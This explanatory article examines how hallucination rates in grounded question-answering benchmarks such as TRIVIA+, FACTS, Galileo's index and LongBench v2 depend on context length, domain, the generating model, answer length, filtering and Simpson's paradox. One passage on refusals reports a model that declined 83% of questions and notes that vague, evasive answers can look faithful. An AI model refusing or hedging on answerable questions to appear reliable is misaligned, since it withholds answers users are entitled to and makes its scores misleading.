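# How hallucination rates vary with context length, domain and generating model in long-context question answering benchmarks

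## What does a hallucination rate measure when the model has been given the source?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions about particular documents: a lease, a medical paper, a company's annual report. The user, or a search system working for the user, hands the model the document along with the question and expects an answer that rests on that document alone. This is a grounded answer, and the text that comes with the question is its source context, or source for short. (Where a search system picks the text, engineers call the arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.)

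When a model answers from a source it has been given, a hallucination is any content in the answer that the source contradicts or does not support. A hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of some smaller unit, that contain a hallucination. Researchers estimate it by running several models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and sources. They often break the result down by source length, domain (the subject area or dataset a question came from) and generating model (the model that wrote the answer).

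### Faithful to the source, true of the world

That definition doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), who built the TRIVIA+ benchmark, give an example in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. A short passage dates the Battle of Gettysburg to 1–3 July 1863 and describes its casualties as the largest of the war. The answer adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. This is close to the figure historians usually give, but the sentence counts as a hallucination because the passage gives no figure.

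Chen and colleagues told their annotators to accept even a plainly false statement if the article makes it. A true answer can also be a hallucination if it contradicts the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source says Google was founded in 2001, so the model's correct answer of 1998 counts as a hallucination.

Readers sometimes need to know what a document says even when it departs from general knowledge. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* mentions contracts that define a term in a non-standard way, and medical instructions for one patient that differ from the usual advice. Researchers call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality", and a model can be better at one than the other. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Google's Gemini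 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, at staying with a supplied document (74.2% against 69.0%) but lower at recalling facts from memory (63.2% against 76.4%).

A hallucination in a grounded answer is usually called intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source neither confirms nor denies. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, illustrate the difference with a source that says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts this source, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported by it. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use the same two terms and note that extrinsic content is not always wrong. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent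 with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts the supplied text or is unsupported by it. The "extrinsic" rates in two papers can therefore measure almost entirely different things.

How often unsupported content is false depends heavily on the task and the model. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. NashNova Research (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, checked answers from far newer models working as financial research agents, and between 43% and 91% of the claims with no support in the agent's own record of its searches and calculations were true. The tasks differ too much for these results to show a trend, but the results do show that a hallucination rate can't be read as a rate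 of false statements. NashNova counts a claim as a hallucination only if it lacks support and outside evidence refutes it, so its rates are lower than the same answers would get under the definition used for TRIVIA+.

### Per answer, per sentence, per claim

The Gettysburg answer has three sentences. The first gives the date, the second gives the place and the casualty figure, and the third calls the battle the turning point of the war. Only the casualty figure is unsupported. The hallucination rate is therefore one in three if we count sentences and one in four if we count claims, meaning single checkable statements. It is 100% if we count answers, because Chen and colleagues label the whole answer by its worst sentence.

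That rule is common. Jacovi and colleagues fail an answer for a single ungrounded claim. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing collection of answers in which annotators had marked each unsupported stretch of text, and counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked stretch.

The consequence is that answer-level rates depend on how much a model writes. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. A one-sentence answer then fails 5% of the time. A ten-sentence answer passes only if all ten sentences are clean, which happens with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. So it fails about 40% of the time. In general, with an error chance of *p* per sentence and *n* sentences, the share of failed answers is

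1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and at twenty sentences it reaches 64%. The model has not become any more careless along the way.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in real text they may well not be. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and suggests that a first error often leads to more. Several earlier studies found more errors towards the end of an answer, but *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no such systematic rise in its own data. If answers are ten sentences long and 5% of all sentences are wrong, 40% of answers fail when errors are independent. Only 5% fail if the wrong sentences all fall together in the same few answers, and 50% fail if no two share an answer.

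One remedy is to adjust for answer length. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of hallucinated spans per hundred words of answer, which removes most of the advantage of short answers.

A different measure, the fabrication rate, uses probe questions, which ask about something deliberately absent from the source, such as a tenant who appears in none of the supplied leases. The right response is to say that the source does not contain the information. The fabrication rate is the share of probe questions to which the model gives a specific answer anyway. Because it counts only questions the source cannot answer, a fabrication rate of 10% describes different behaviour from a hallucination rate of 10% on ordinary questions, and neither rate can be converted into the other.

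### Who or what decides that an answer is unsupported

There are three main ways to measure a hallucination rate. In the first, people compare answers that models produced in the normal way with the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for summaries, and most of its annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. Agreement between annotators working alone was sometimes no better than chance, but it rose sharply once they discussed their differences. Human labels come closest to a careful reader's verdict on realistic text, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and even experts miss errors.

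The second way replaces the reader with a language model acting as a judge. The judge receives the source, the question and the answer, and returns a verdict on the whole answer or on each sentence. Jacovi and colleagues average the verdicts of three judges from different companies. A judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes directly affect the measured rate.

The third way is to generate the documents from known facts. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) fills a database with invented people, dates and sums of money, and a program uses templates to turn these into leases and other business documents. The database is also the answer key, so a program can score the answers, and whoever runs the test knows which facts are absent. This scoring is consistent at any length and needs no human labels or judge. The weakness is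 that the documents are artificial. Roig claims that a system that fails on them will also fail on real documents, but does not claim that success carries over.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain by saying that the source does not contain the answer. The guide to long-context evaluation separates correct refusals, where the information is missing, from incorrect refusals, where it is present, and from invented answers. A simple hallucination rate counts only invented answers. An incorrect refusal can pass as faithful because it makes no unsupported claim about the subject, so a model that refused every question could have a hallucination rate of zero.

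Readers need the refusal rate to interpret a hallucination rate, because the result can depend heavily on whether refusals count in the denominator. Bang and colleagues' test shows this, and although its models answer short factual questions from memory rather than from a supplied source, the arithmetic is the same. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of the remainder wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4% and got 45% of the remainder wrong. Their error rates are therefore nearly equal over attempted answers. Over all questions, the Llama model gave a wrong answer to about 8% and GPT-4o to about 43%, which makes the Llama model look five times safer. But the Llama model also answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

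A vague answer is a milder form of the same evasion. If the user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies that the company faced challenges, the reply is fully grounded but useless. Jacovi and colleagues disqualify such answers and count them as inaccurate, which lowers their models' scores by 1% to 5%. Some of the failures in their final scores are therefore not hallucinations.

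### How long is long?

Some benchmarks give the length of a source in characters, others in words or tokens. A token, the unit in which models read text, is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the language and the model, so conversions are rough, but they are good enough to show that benchmarks use "long" for different lengths.

| Benchmark | Source length as reported | Roughly, in tokens |
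|---|---|---|
| FaithBench (Bao and colleagues) | middle half of passages: 106–380 words | 137–494 |
| TRIVIA+ (Chen and colleagues) | "long" group: over 5,000 characters; longest source 94,000 | over 1,250; longest 23,500 |
| FACTS Grounding (Jacovi and colleagues) | mean 2,500 tokens; longest 32,000 | as reported |
| RIKER (Roig) | 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens | as reported |

Roig calls the database method RIKER. The three lengths come from a second study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), whose shortest setting is longer than the longest source in TRIVIA+. A source just over the TRIVIA+ threshold would fill about two pages of print, while 200,000 tokens is longer than most novels. A finding about "long contexts" from one of these benchmarks may therefore not hold at the lengths the other covers, and their results can differ without either being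 wrong.

### Chance and confounding

Every rate comes from a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples if the method's assumptions hold. If 20 answers out of 100 contain a hallucination, the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 12% to 28%. If 80 out of 400 do, the rate is still 20% but the interval narrows to 16% to 24%, because halving the width takes four times as many answers. On the document test from Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each plus or minus 2.1 points, so their order could easily be due to which questions were sampled.

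Collecting more data does not remove confounding, which occurs when two groups differ in some way other than the one under study and that other difference causes the gap in their rates. For example, a hospital with the best doctors can have the highest death rate because it takes the sickest patients.

A model's hallucination rate can likewise differ between short and long documents because the mix of questions differs, even when length itself has no effect. For example, a model might hallucinate on 10% of lookup questions and 40% of calculation questions, whatever the length of the source. If calculations make up 80% of a benchmark's questions about short sources and 20% of those about long ones, with lookups making up the rest, the model's rate will be 34% on short sources and 16% on long ones.

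## What does a benchmark with all three breakdowns report?

TRIVIA+, the benchmark behind the Gettysburg example, gives hallucination rates by domain, source length and generating model, and its rate falls as the sources get longer. But Chen and colleagues built it to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to flag unsupported answers automatically.

A detector test needs many realistic hallucinations. An earlier benchmark, HaluEval, used wrong answers that a model had been instructed to write, and these were too easy to spot. One detector scored 0.996 out of 1 on them, compared with 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues therefore collected mistakes that models make without being told to, and looked for them where they were likely. The three breakdowns are in an appendix, as background to the detector results, and describe a collection that Chen and colleagues deliberately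 enriched with errors.

### Five datasets and three models

The questions and sources come from five older datasets, which are the "domains" in the TRIVIA+ tables. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. MS MARCO also uses web searches, while CovidQA uses medical articles about Covid-19. DROP pairs paragraphs with questions that require some reasoning, such as counting or subtracting, as well as finding the right sentence. A difference between two domains may therefore reflect the subject, the type of question or the kind of document.

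Three models wrote the answers: Google's Gemma-7b, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7b, and a commercial model that Chen and colleagues say they cannot name for legal reasons. They disclose only that it has more than 150 billion parameters and came out in 2024. It appears in their tables as "SOTA" (state of the art), a label that is now out of date. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models hallucinate.

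The median source has 2,800 characters, which is also the length of the longest source in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. The mean is higher, at 9,300 characters, because a minority of the sources are very long. Given that mean and the size of each length group, the average source in the "over 5,000 characters" group works out to between 22,000 and 30,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 to 7,500 tokens.

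### A filter based on word overlap

Most answers to easy questions are correct, and Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid paying people to confirm this. They first compared model answers with the human-written reference answers from the original datasets, using ROUGE, a word-overlap score that runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical text). They kept cases that scored below 0.1 because they expected answers that share almost no words with the reference to be wrong more often.

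That is reasonable, but low overlap has other causes too. Suppose the reference answer is "1863". The wrong answer "1864" scores zero, but so does "The passage does not say", which invents nothing. A correct answer can also score close to zero if it is long. In a common version of ROUGE, an answer of *n* words that contains the whole reference of *m* words, in order, scores

2*m* / (*m* + *n*)

A correct answer scores below 0.1 once it reaches 20 words if the reference is one word long, or 96 words if the reference is five words long. Chen and colleagues do not specify which version of the score they used. A version that ignored answer length would put fewer correct answers below 0.1.

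*The Illusion of Progress* illustrates how loose the link is by comparing a ROUGE cut-off of 0.3 with three annotators' verdicts on 200 answers that a small Mistral model gave to Natural Questions queries. Scores below the cut-off caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers they flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately includes many answers on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, so the 40% figure would probably be higher in an ordinary sample.

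Annotators found hallucinations in 1,123 (34.8%) of the 3,224 TRIVIA+ answers they labelled. Among these answers, all of which had passed the filter, the rate was 37% for ROUGE scores below 0.01 and 20% for scores between 0.01 and 0.1. The filter therefore concentrated the errors, as intended. It also tends to exclude short answers that get the main fact right and then add an invented detail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such subtle hallucinations may be under-represented.

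### How people labelled the answers

Eighteen annotators, all fluent in English, labelled the data after two rounds of training. *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), the disclosure form that accompanies the paper, describes them as internal to the authors' organization, so they did not come from a crowdsourcing site.

Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels. "Supported" and "Supplementary" sentences count as faithful, and "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" sentences count as hallucinations. "Supplementary" is for remarks that aren't relevant to the question, such as a note that the answer is based on the model's reading of the article.

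For about a third of the data, two people labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, a final two labelled it. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators, identified with a statistical model that estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the other two thirds. A majority vote set each sentence's label, and the whole answer took the label of its worst sentence. Voting mattered because a single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time.

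The annotators' written guidelines are strict. An answer that correctly calls Pete Docter Pixar's chief creative officer is labelled "Not Mentioned" because the article doesn't give his job. An answer that gives the right share price for Bank of America but dates it 8 August 2024 is labelled "Contradicted" because the source is timestamped 1 August. If two labels seemed equally apt, annotators had to choose the harsher one. They also ticked a box when an answer called the question unanswerable, but none of the three breakdowns shows these refusals separately, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect them.

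Most of the hallucinations in TRIVIA+ are contradictions. Chen and colleagues do not report the split, but it can be worked out from another of their tables, which gives the percentage of "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" answers that each of six detectors caught in a test set of 645 answers. Together with each detector's overall catch rate, those percentages fit 197 contradicted answers and 27 with unmentioned content, which makes 88% of the hallucinated answers contradictions.

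Two features of the design make "Contradicted" labels more common. The filter selects answers that differ from the reference, and if the source contains the correct answer, a different one will usually contradict it. The worst-sentence rule also labels an answer "Contradicted" if it has both contradicted and unsupported claims. The Gettysburg answer, which gets the date right but adds an unsupported casualty figure, is therefore unusual in the benchmark it illustrates. The TRIVIA+ rates mostly measure how often a model gets the answer wrong when given the source text, and are much less informative about how often it adds unsupported details to a correct answer.

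### The three breakdowns

Chen and colleagues report each breakdown in a table of its own. Here they are together, with the 95% confidence intervals as published:

| Breakdown | Group | Hallucination rate | 95% interval | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | CovidQA | 14.4% | 9.5–21.2% | 139 |
| | MS MARCO | 18.1% | 15.5–21.0% | 763 |
| | Natural Questions | 29.4% | 26.1–32.9% | 674 |
| | TriviaQA | 31.7% | 26.8–37.1% | 309 |
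| | DROP | 50.0% | 47.3–52.6% | 1,339 |
| Source length | under 1,000 characters | 40.0% | 36.8–43.2% | 886 |
| | 1,000–5,000 characters | 36.6% | 34.1–39.2% | 1,355 |
| | over 5,000 characters | 27.8% | 25.1–30.7% | 983 |
| Generating model | unnamed model | 18.4% | 16.1–20.9% | 1,006 |
| | Gemma-7b | 41.2% | 37.1–45.4% | 532 |
| | Mixtral 8x7b | 42.6% | 40.3–45.0% | 1,686 |

Hallucination rates vary least by context length, with 12 points between the highest and lowest rates, compared with 24 points by model and 36 points by domain. The rate falls as length increases, mostly between the middle and longest groups. The 3.4-point difference between the short and middle groups could be due to chance, as could the gap between Gemma and Mixtral.

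DROP supplies 42% of the answers and 60% of the hallucinations. Without it, the overall hallucination rate would be 24% instead of 35%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many DROP questions were included, which depended on the builders' choices and their filter.

### Numbers that do not fit the description

Each of the three tables adds up to 3,224 answers, which is the whole dataset, although the captions label them as covering only the "test split", the 645 answers set aside for testing detectors. This looks like a mistake only in the captions, because multiplying the rates by the group sizes gives about 1,123 hallucinated answers in every table, which matches the published total.

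The numbers of answers per model are harder to explain. According to the main text, Chen and colleagues put each selected question to all three models, so each model should have the same number of answers. Instead, they have 1,006, 532 and 1,686, and the total isn't divisible by three. If each model answered a question only once, no more than 532 questions can have answers from all three, and at least 680 of Mixtral's answers must be to questions with no answer from the unnamed model in the dataset.

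The paper also describes the filter in two ways. According to the main text, Chen and colleagues filtered on the unnamed model's answers alone, then gave the surviving questions to Gemma and Mixtral. According to the appendix, they compared "each LLM's answer" with the reference and prioritized those with the least overlap.

The appendix's description seems more likely to be correct. Filtering each model's answers separately would leave unequal numbers of answers. The table of hallucination rates by ROUGE score also stops at 0.1, whereas under the main text's procedure the answers from Gemma and Mixtral could have any score. Neither clue is conclusive, because the researchers may have discarded answers for reasons they don't mention, and the ROUGE table may group questions by the unnamed model's score.

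### Why it matters whose answers went through the filter

Suppose the main text is right, and that a strong model hallucinates on 5% of 1,000 questions and a weak one on 20%. The filter keeps all 50 questions on which the strong model hallucinated and 95 of the other 950. On these 145 questions, the strong model's rate is 34%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the weak model's rate is still 20%, so it looks better than the strong one. If the weak model hallucinates on every question that the strong one does, its rate rises to 45%. The models are then ranked correctly, but the ratio between their rates has fallen from 4 to 1.3.

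Researchers have seen this effect in other kinds of test. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to remove the easy questions from four datasets. Scores generally fell, most of all for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. The filtered sets contained a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models relied on the most debatable labels.

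A newer example is *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), which gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options, without the questions, for 11,990 items from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Haiku still picked the right option 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Ovcharov then discarded the items that Haiku could usually answer this way. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20%, worse than guessing, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 52%. Some of that gap exists because GPT-5.6 is the stronger model, but Haiku's drop from 38% to 20% comes entirely from the selection.

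If Chen and colleagues selected questions using only the unnamed model's answers, the selection was unfavourable to that model, yet it still had by far the lowest hallucination rate. Its true advantage over Gemma and Mixtral would then probably be larger than the table shows.

If the appendix is right, the bias could go either way, because each model's rate then depends on how it phrases its correct answers. For example, two models might each hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 questions, with all of those answers passing the filter. If one model is terse, perhaps only 15% of its 900 correct answers have low enough overlap to pass as well. If the other is wordy, half of its correct answers might pass. The terse model's hallucination rate would then be 100 out of 235 answers, or 43%, and the wordy model's would be 100 out of 550, or 18%. Two equally reliable models would therefore have almost exactly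 the rates of Mixtral and the unnamed model.

That probably isn't the full explanation in TRIVIA+, since a wordier model should also have contributed more answers, and the unnamed model contributed fewer than Mixtral. The table implies about 185 hallucinated answers from the unnamed model, 219 from Gemma and 719 from Mixtral. If all three models had answered the same questions and every low-overlap answer had gone into the dataset, Gemma would look nearly as reliable as the unnamed model by these counts, although Gemma's published rate is more than twice as high. Chen and colleagues do not say whether either condition holds.

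### What the rates would be without the filter

None of the figures in the table estimates how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. To get from one to the other, we would need to know the share *s* of all answers that pass the filter and the hallucination rate *u* among those that don't. The ordinary rate is then

*s* × (rate in TRIVIA+) + (1 − *s*) × *u*

With an overall rate of 35% and *u* assumed to be 5%, the ordinary rate would be 8% if one answer in ten passes the filter and 14% if three in ten do. Chen and colleagues publish neither *s* nor *u*. The drop from 37% to 20% as overlap rises only suggests *u* is fairly low.

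The same formula applies to every row of the table, but *s* may differ between rows. It probably varies between datasets, because a long correct answer passes the filter much more easily when the reference is a single word or number. These differences can reverse the ranking of two groups. If *u* is 5% in both, a group with a filtered rate of 40% has an ordinary rate of 8.5% when a tenth of its answers pass. A group with a filtered rate of 28% has a higher ordinary rate, about 12%, when three tenths of its answers pass.

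Chen and colleagues also report the three breakdowns separately. They do not report how the DROP questions are spread across the length groups, or how many of them each model answered. If most of the short sources came from DROP, the short group would have a high rate regardless of the effect of length.

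## Why does the group with the longest sources have the lowest rate?

The group with the longest sources probably has the lowest rate because DROP, the dataset with by far the highest rate, consists of short paragraphs. In TRIVIA+, it adds many errors to the two shorter length groups and almost none to the long group. The totals that Chen and colleagues published show that this could account for the whole fall in the rate, but they aren't enough to prove it.

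### Subtracting DROP

Suppose that no DROP passage runs to more than 5,000 characters. All 1,339 DROP answers then belong to the short and middle groups, and we can subtract them. Multiplying each published rate by the size of its group gives the number of hallucinated answers:

| Answers | Number | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources up to 5,000 characters, all datasets | 2,241 | 850 | 37.9% |
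| DROP | 1,339 | 669 | 50.0% |
| Sources up to 5,000 characters, without DROP | 902 | 181 | 20.1% |
| Sources over 5,000 characters | 983 | 273 | 27.8% |

Among the other four datasets, then, the rate is 20% on the shorter sources and 28% on the long ones. The trend has reversed. (The short and middle groups have to stay merged here, because the average DROP passage is close to the 1,000-character line between them and the split is unpublished.)

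This is a calculation from published totals, and it rests on an assumption about DROP's passages. How safe is that assumption?

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built DROP from about 7,000 Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games, and paid crowd workers to write questions about them. Average passage length ranges from 192 to 213 words across the parts of the dataset, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 characters. Chen and colleagues took their sources directly from the original datasets, so the passages should have the same lengths in TRIVIA+.

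Some DROP passages could be much longer than the average. Dua and colleagues give no maximum, but we can estimate one from prompt lengths. EvalScope's *DROP*, a documentation page for a model-testing tool, covers the full prompts for 9,536 DROP questions. The shortest prompt has 4,638 characters, the average 5,454 and the longest 9,893. Each prompt contains three worked examples as well as the passage and question. If the examples are always the same, as the template suggests, prompts differ in length only because of the passage and question. The longest passage and question are then about 5,255 characters longer than the shortest, while the average is only 816 longer. If the average is about 1,150 characters, the shortest is around 350 and the longest around 5,600.

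So a few DROP passages may well exceed 5,000 characters, and the question is how many it would take to undo the reversal. Let *k* be the number of DROP answers in the long group, half of them hallucinated. Without DROP, the two rates become

(181 + *k*/2) / (902 + *k*) for sources up to 5,000 characters

(273 − *k*/2) / (983 − *k*) for longer ones

and they meet, at 24.1%, when *k* is about 140. The reversal therefore survives unless more than one DROP answer in ten has a source of over 5,000 characters. EvalScope's figures don't make that arithmetically impossible, but they make it very odd. A tenth of all questions would have to come from passages within a few hundred characters of the maximum, while the rest averaged only about 700 characters.

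The threshold depends on the 50% rate. If models hallucinated on 70% of DROP's longest passages, about 79 answers on those passages would be enough. Even if they hallucinated on all of them, it would still take 48.

### The reversal is fragile too

None of this shows that longer sources raise the hallucination rate. Like DROP, MS MARCO has short sources, and its rate is low (18.1%), so removing it as well would raise the rates of the shorter groups.

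Chen and colleagues list two other benchmarks that draw on MS MARCO. One is the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, where no source exceeds 2,800 characters. In the other, the sources average 3,100 characters, with a maximum of 5,990. Most of the MS MARCO sources in TRIVIA+ are probably under 5,000 characters as well. Suppose that all of them are. Taking away their 763 answers, 138 of them hallucinated, leaves only Natural Questions, TriviaQA and CovidQA:

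| Answers from the three remaining datasets | Number | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources up to 5,000 characters | 139 | 43 | 30.9% |
| Sources over 5,000 characters | 983 | 273 | 27.8% |

The rate now falls with length again, but only by three points, which is too small a gap to distinguish from chance with 139 answers in the smaller group. The gap also depends heavily on the assumption. Moving about 40 of the 763 MS MARCO answers into the long group would make the two rates equal, and moving more would give the long group the higher rate.

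The published totals are therefore compatible with a rate that rises with length, stays level or falls slightly once the datasets are held fixed. They do not show that length causes the 10-point drop between sources under 5,000 characters and longer ones, because DROP alone can produce it.

### The models may be unevenly spread as well

Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers in each length group came from each model, and the models hallucinate at very different rates. If the unnamed commercial model wrote 61% of the answers about long sources and Mixtral wrote the other 39%, each hallucinating at its usual rate (18.4% and 42.6%), the rate would be 27.8% for the long group and 37.9% for everything else. This matches the published rates, even if neither length nor DROP had any effect.

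There is no evidence for such a lopsided split. Overall, the unnamed model wrote 31% of the answers. But some unevenness is likely, because a model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* (2024), a ranking of 22 models, lists Gemma-7b's window as 8,000 tokens, and the longest source in TRIVIA+ is about three times that. Gemma may have few answers in the long group because many of the sources didn't fit.

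Even if all 532 Gemma answers were about shorter sources, leaving them out would lower the rate for those sources only from 37.9% to 36.9%. How the answers are split between Mixtral and the unnamed model could affect the comparison with longer sources far more, in either direction.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox: a trend in the combined data disappears or turns round when one splits the data into groups. In the textbook form, every group shows the opposite trend to the total. TRIVIA+ isn't quite that, because if DROP has no long passages there is no trend within DROP to look at. An invented example with two datasets shows the full effect:

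| | Short sources | Rate | Long sources | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 800 answers | 50% | 100 answers | 60% |
| Lookup questions | 200 answers | 15% | 900 answers | 25% |
| Combined | 1,000 answers | 43% | 1,000 answers | 28.5% |

Longer sources raise the model's hallucination rate by 10 points on both hard and easy questions, but the shift from hard questions to easy ones lowers its combined rate by 14.5 points.

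*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists two milder forms of the paradox. In Yule's association paradox, the total shows a trend even though the groups show none. In the amalgamation paradox, the trend in the total is stronger, or weaker, than in any of the groups. Which of these TRIVIA+ illustrates depends on the length of the sources its MS MARCO answers are about. If nearly all are about shorter sources, the case looks like Yule's.

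### Standardisation

The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between a young country and an old one. The combined rate at each length is an average of the datasets' rates, weighted by however many answers each dataset happens to have at that length. Standardisation replaces those shifting weights with fixed ones. For datasets 1, 2 and so on, with weights *w* that add up to 1, the standardised rate at length *L* is

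*R*(*L*) = *w*₁ × *r*₁(*L*) + *w*₂ × *r*₂(*L*) + …

where *r*₁(*L*) is the first dataset's hallucination rate at that length. The essential thing is that the weights are the same at every length. In the invented example, giving each kind of question a weight of one half yields

(50% + 15%) / 2 = 32.5% for short sources

(60% + 25%) / 2 = 42.5% for long ones

and the 10-point rise is visible again. Here any other fixed weights would give the same 10 points, because both kinds of question got worse by the same amount.

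Real data are rarely as simple as the example. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a Simpson's reversal. One is confounding, as in the example, and the other is that the groups respond differently. Suppose that longer sources lowered the rate on reasoning questions from 50% to 40% and raised it on lookup questions from 15% to 25%. With equal weights, the average would be 32.5% at both lengths, which would hide both changes. With 80% of the weight on lookup questions, it would rise from 22% to 28%, and with 80% on reasoning questions, it would fall from 43% to 37%. No choice of weights is the correct one, so it is better to report the rate for each question type.

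*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes a related adjustment to whole benchmarks. It measured how evenly models perform across the subject areas of 19 benchmarks, then removed questions from over-represented areas. This substantially shifted the overall scores on the benchmarks with the most uneven performance.

Standardising TRIVIA+ would require hallucination rates broken down by both dataset and source length, ideally for each model separately. DROP could not be included if it has no long passages, because it would have no long-source rate to weight. The comparison would have to use datasets with enough short and long sources. Chen and colleagues have released the annotated data, so somebody could produce this breakdown. The explanation given here for the falling trend is plausible, but only the breakdown can confirm it.

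### Galileo's index

Hallucination figures also improved on longer sources in a benchmark that predates TRIVIA+, the index that Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, published in July 2024. Its models are out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest, but its design is a clear example of length and source changing together.

Galileo tested models on short sources (under 5,000 tokens), medium ones (5,000 to 25,000) and long ones (40,000 to 100,000). OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer several times, and the score was the average share of answers it found to be supported, with 1.0 being perfect. Most models scored highest at medium length, which Galileo called "the sweet spot for most LLMs". *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a write-up in the newsletter The Batch, raised the question of whether developers should give models more context than they seem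 to need.

That advice doesn't follow, because the short and medium tests used different sources and questions. According to Galileo's *Methodology*, the short test used four public datasets and two of Galileo's own. The public ones were DROP and MS MARCO again, along with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and ConvFinQA, whose questions require financial calculations over a conversation. For the medium and long tests, Galileo cut up a company's "10k documents", asked one question, and hid the passage with the answer at 20 different positions. Galileo wanted a question that models would always get right when the source was short.

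The short test required reasoning and arithmetic, while the medium test required finding a single fact that Galileo had chosen because it was easy to retrieve. It is unsurprising that models did better on the medium test.

The Batch describes the longer documents as coming from private companies, which seems to be a misreading. A 10-K is the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the regulator, and the sample question in Galileo's *A Ranking & Evaluation Framework For LLM Hallucinations* is about staff turnover at Nvidia, a public company.

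The scoring may also have changed between tests. Galileo says that in the medium and long tests, the judge checked whether the response contained the relevant answer. Under that rule, a model that wrongly said the documents didn't contain the answer would lose the point without having invented anything. The set of models also shrank. Gemma-7b had the lowest score that Galileo singled out on the short test (0.65), and its context window was too small for most of the medium test.

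Between the medium and long tests, by contrast, the type of document and question stayed the same. These are the scores of some of the models that took all three:

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

All four models improved from short to medium sources, but the task also changed between those two groups. From medium to long sources, the task stayed the same, and two models remained at the ceiling while two got worse. Haiku began to do worse above 60,000 tokens. Only the medium and long columns of this index are therefore useful for studying the effect of length.

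### LongBench v2

A benchmark can have the same problem without any change in its format. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, collected 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, each with four options. The benchmark measures accuracy, not hallucination, and random guessing scores 25%. Its builders sorted the questions by the length of the source in words:

| | Under 32,000 words | 32,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 |
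|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 180 | 215 | 108 |
| o1-preview | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.4% | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Human experts | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

OpenAI's o1-preview and Alibaba's Qwen model do worst on medium-length documents and better on the longest ones. The human experts, who had 15 minutes per question, do best on medium-length documents and worst on the shortest. This is hard to explain if length is what makes a question difficult.

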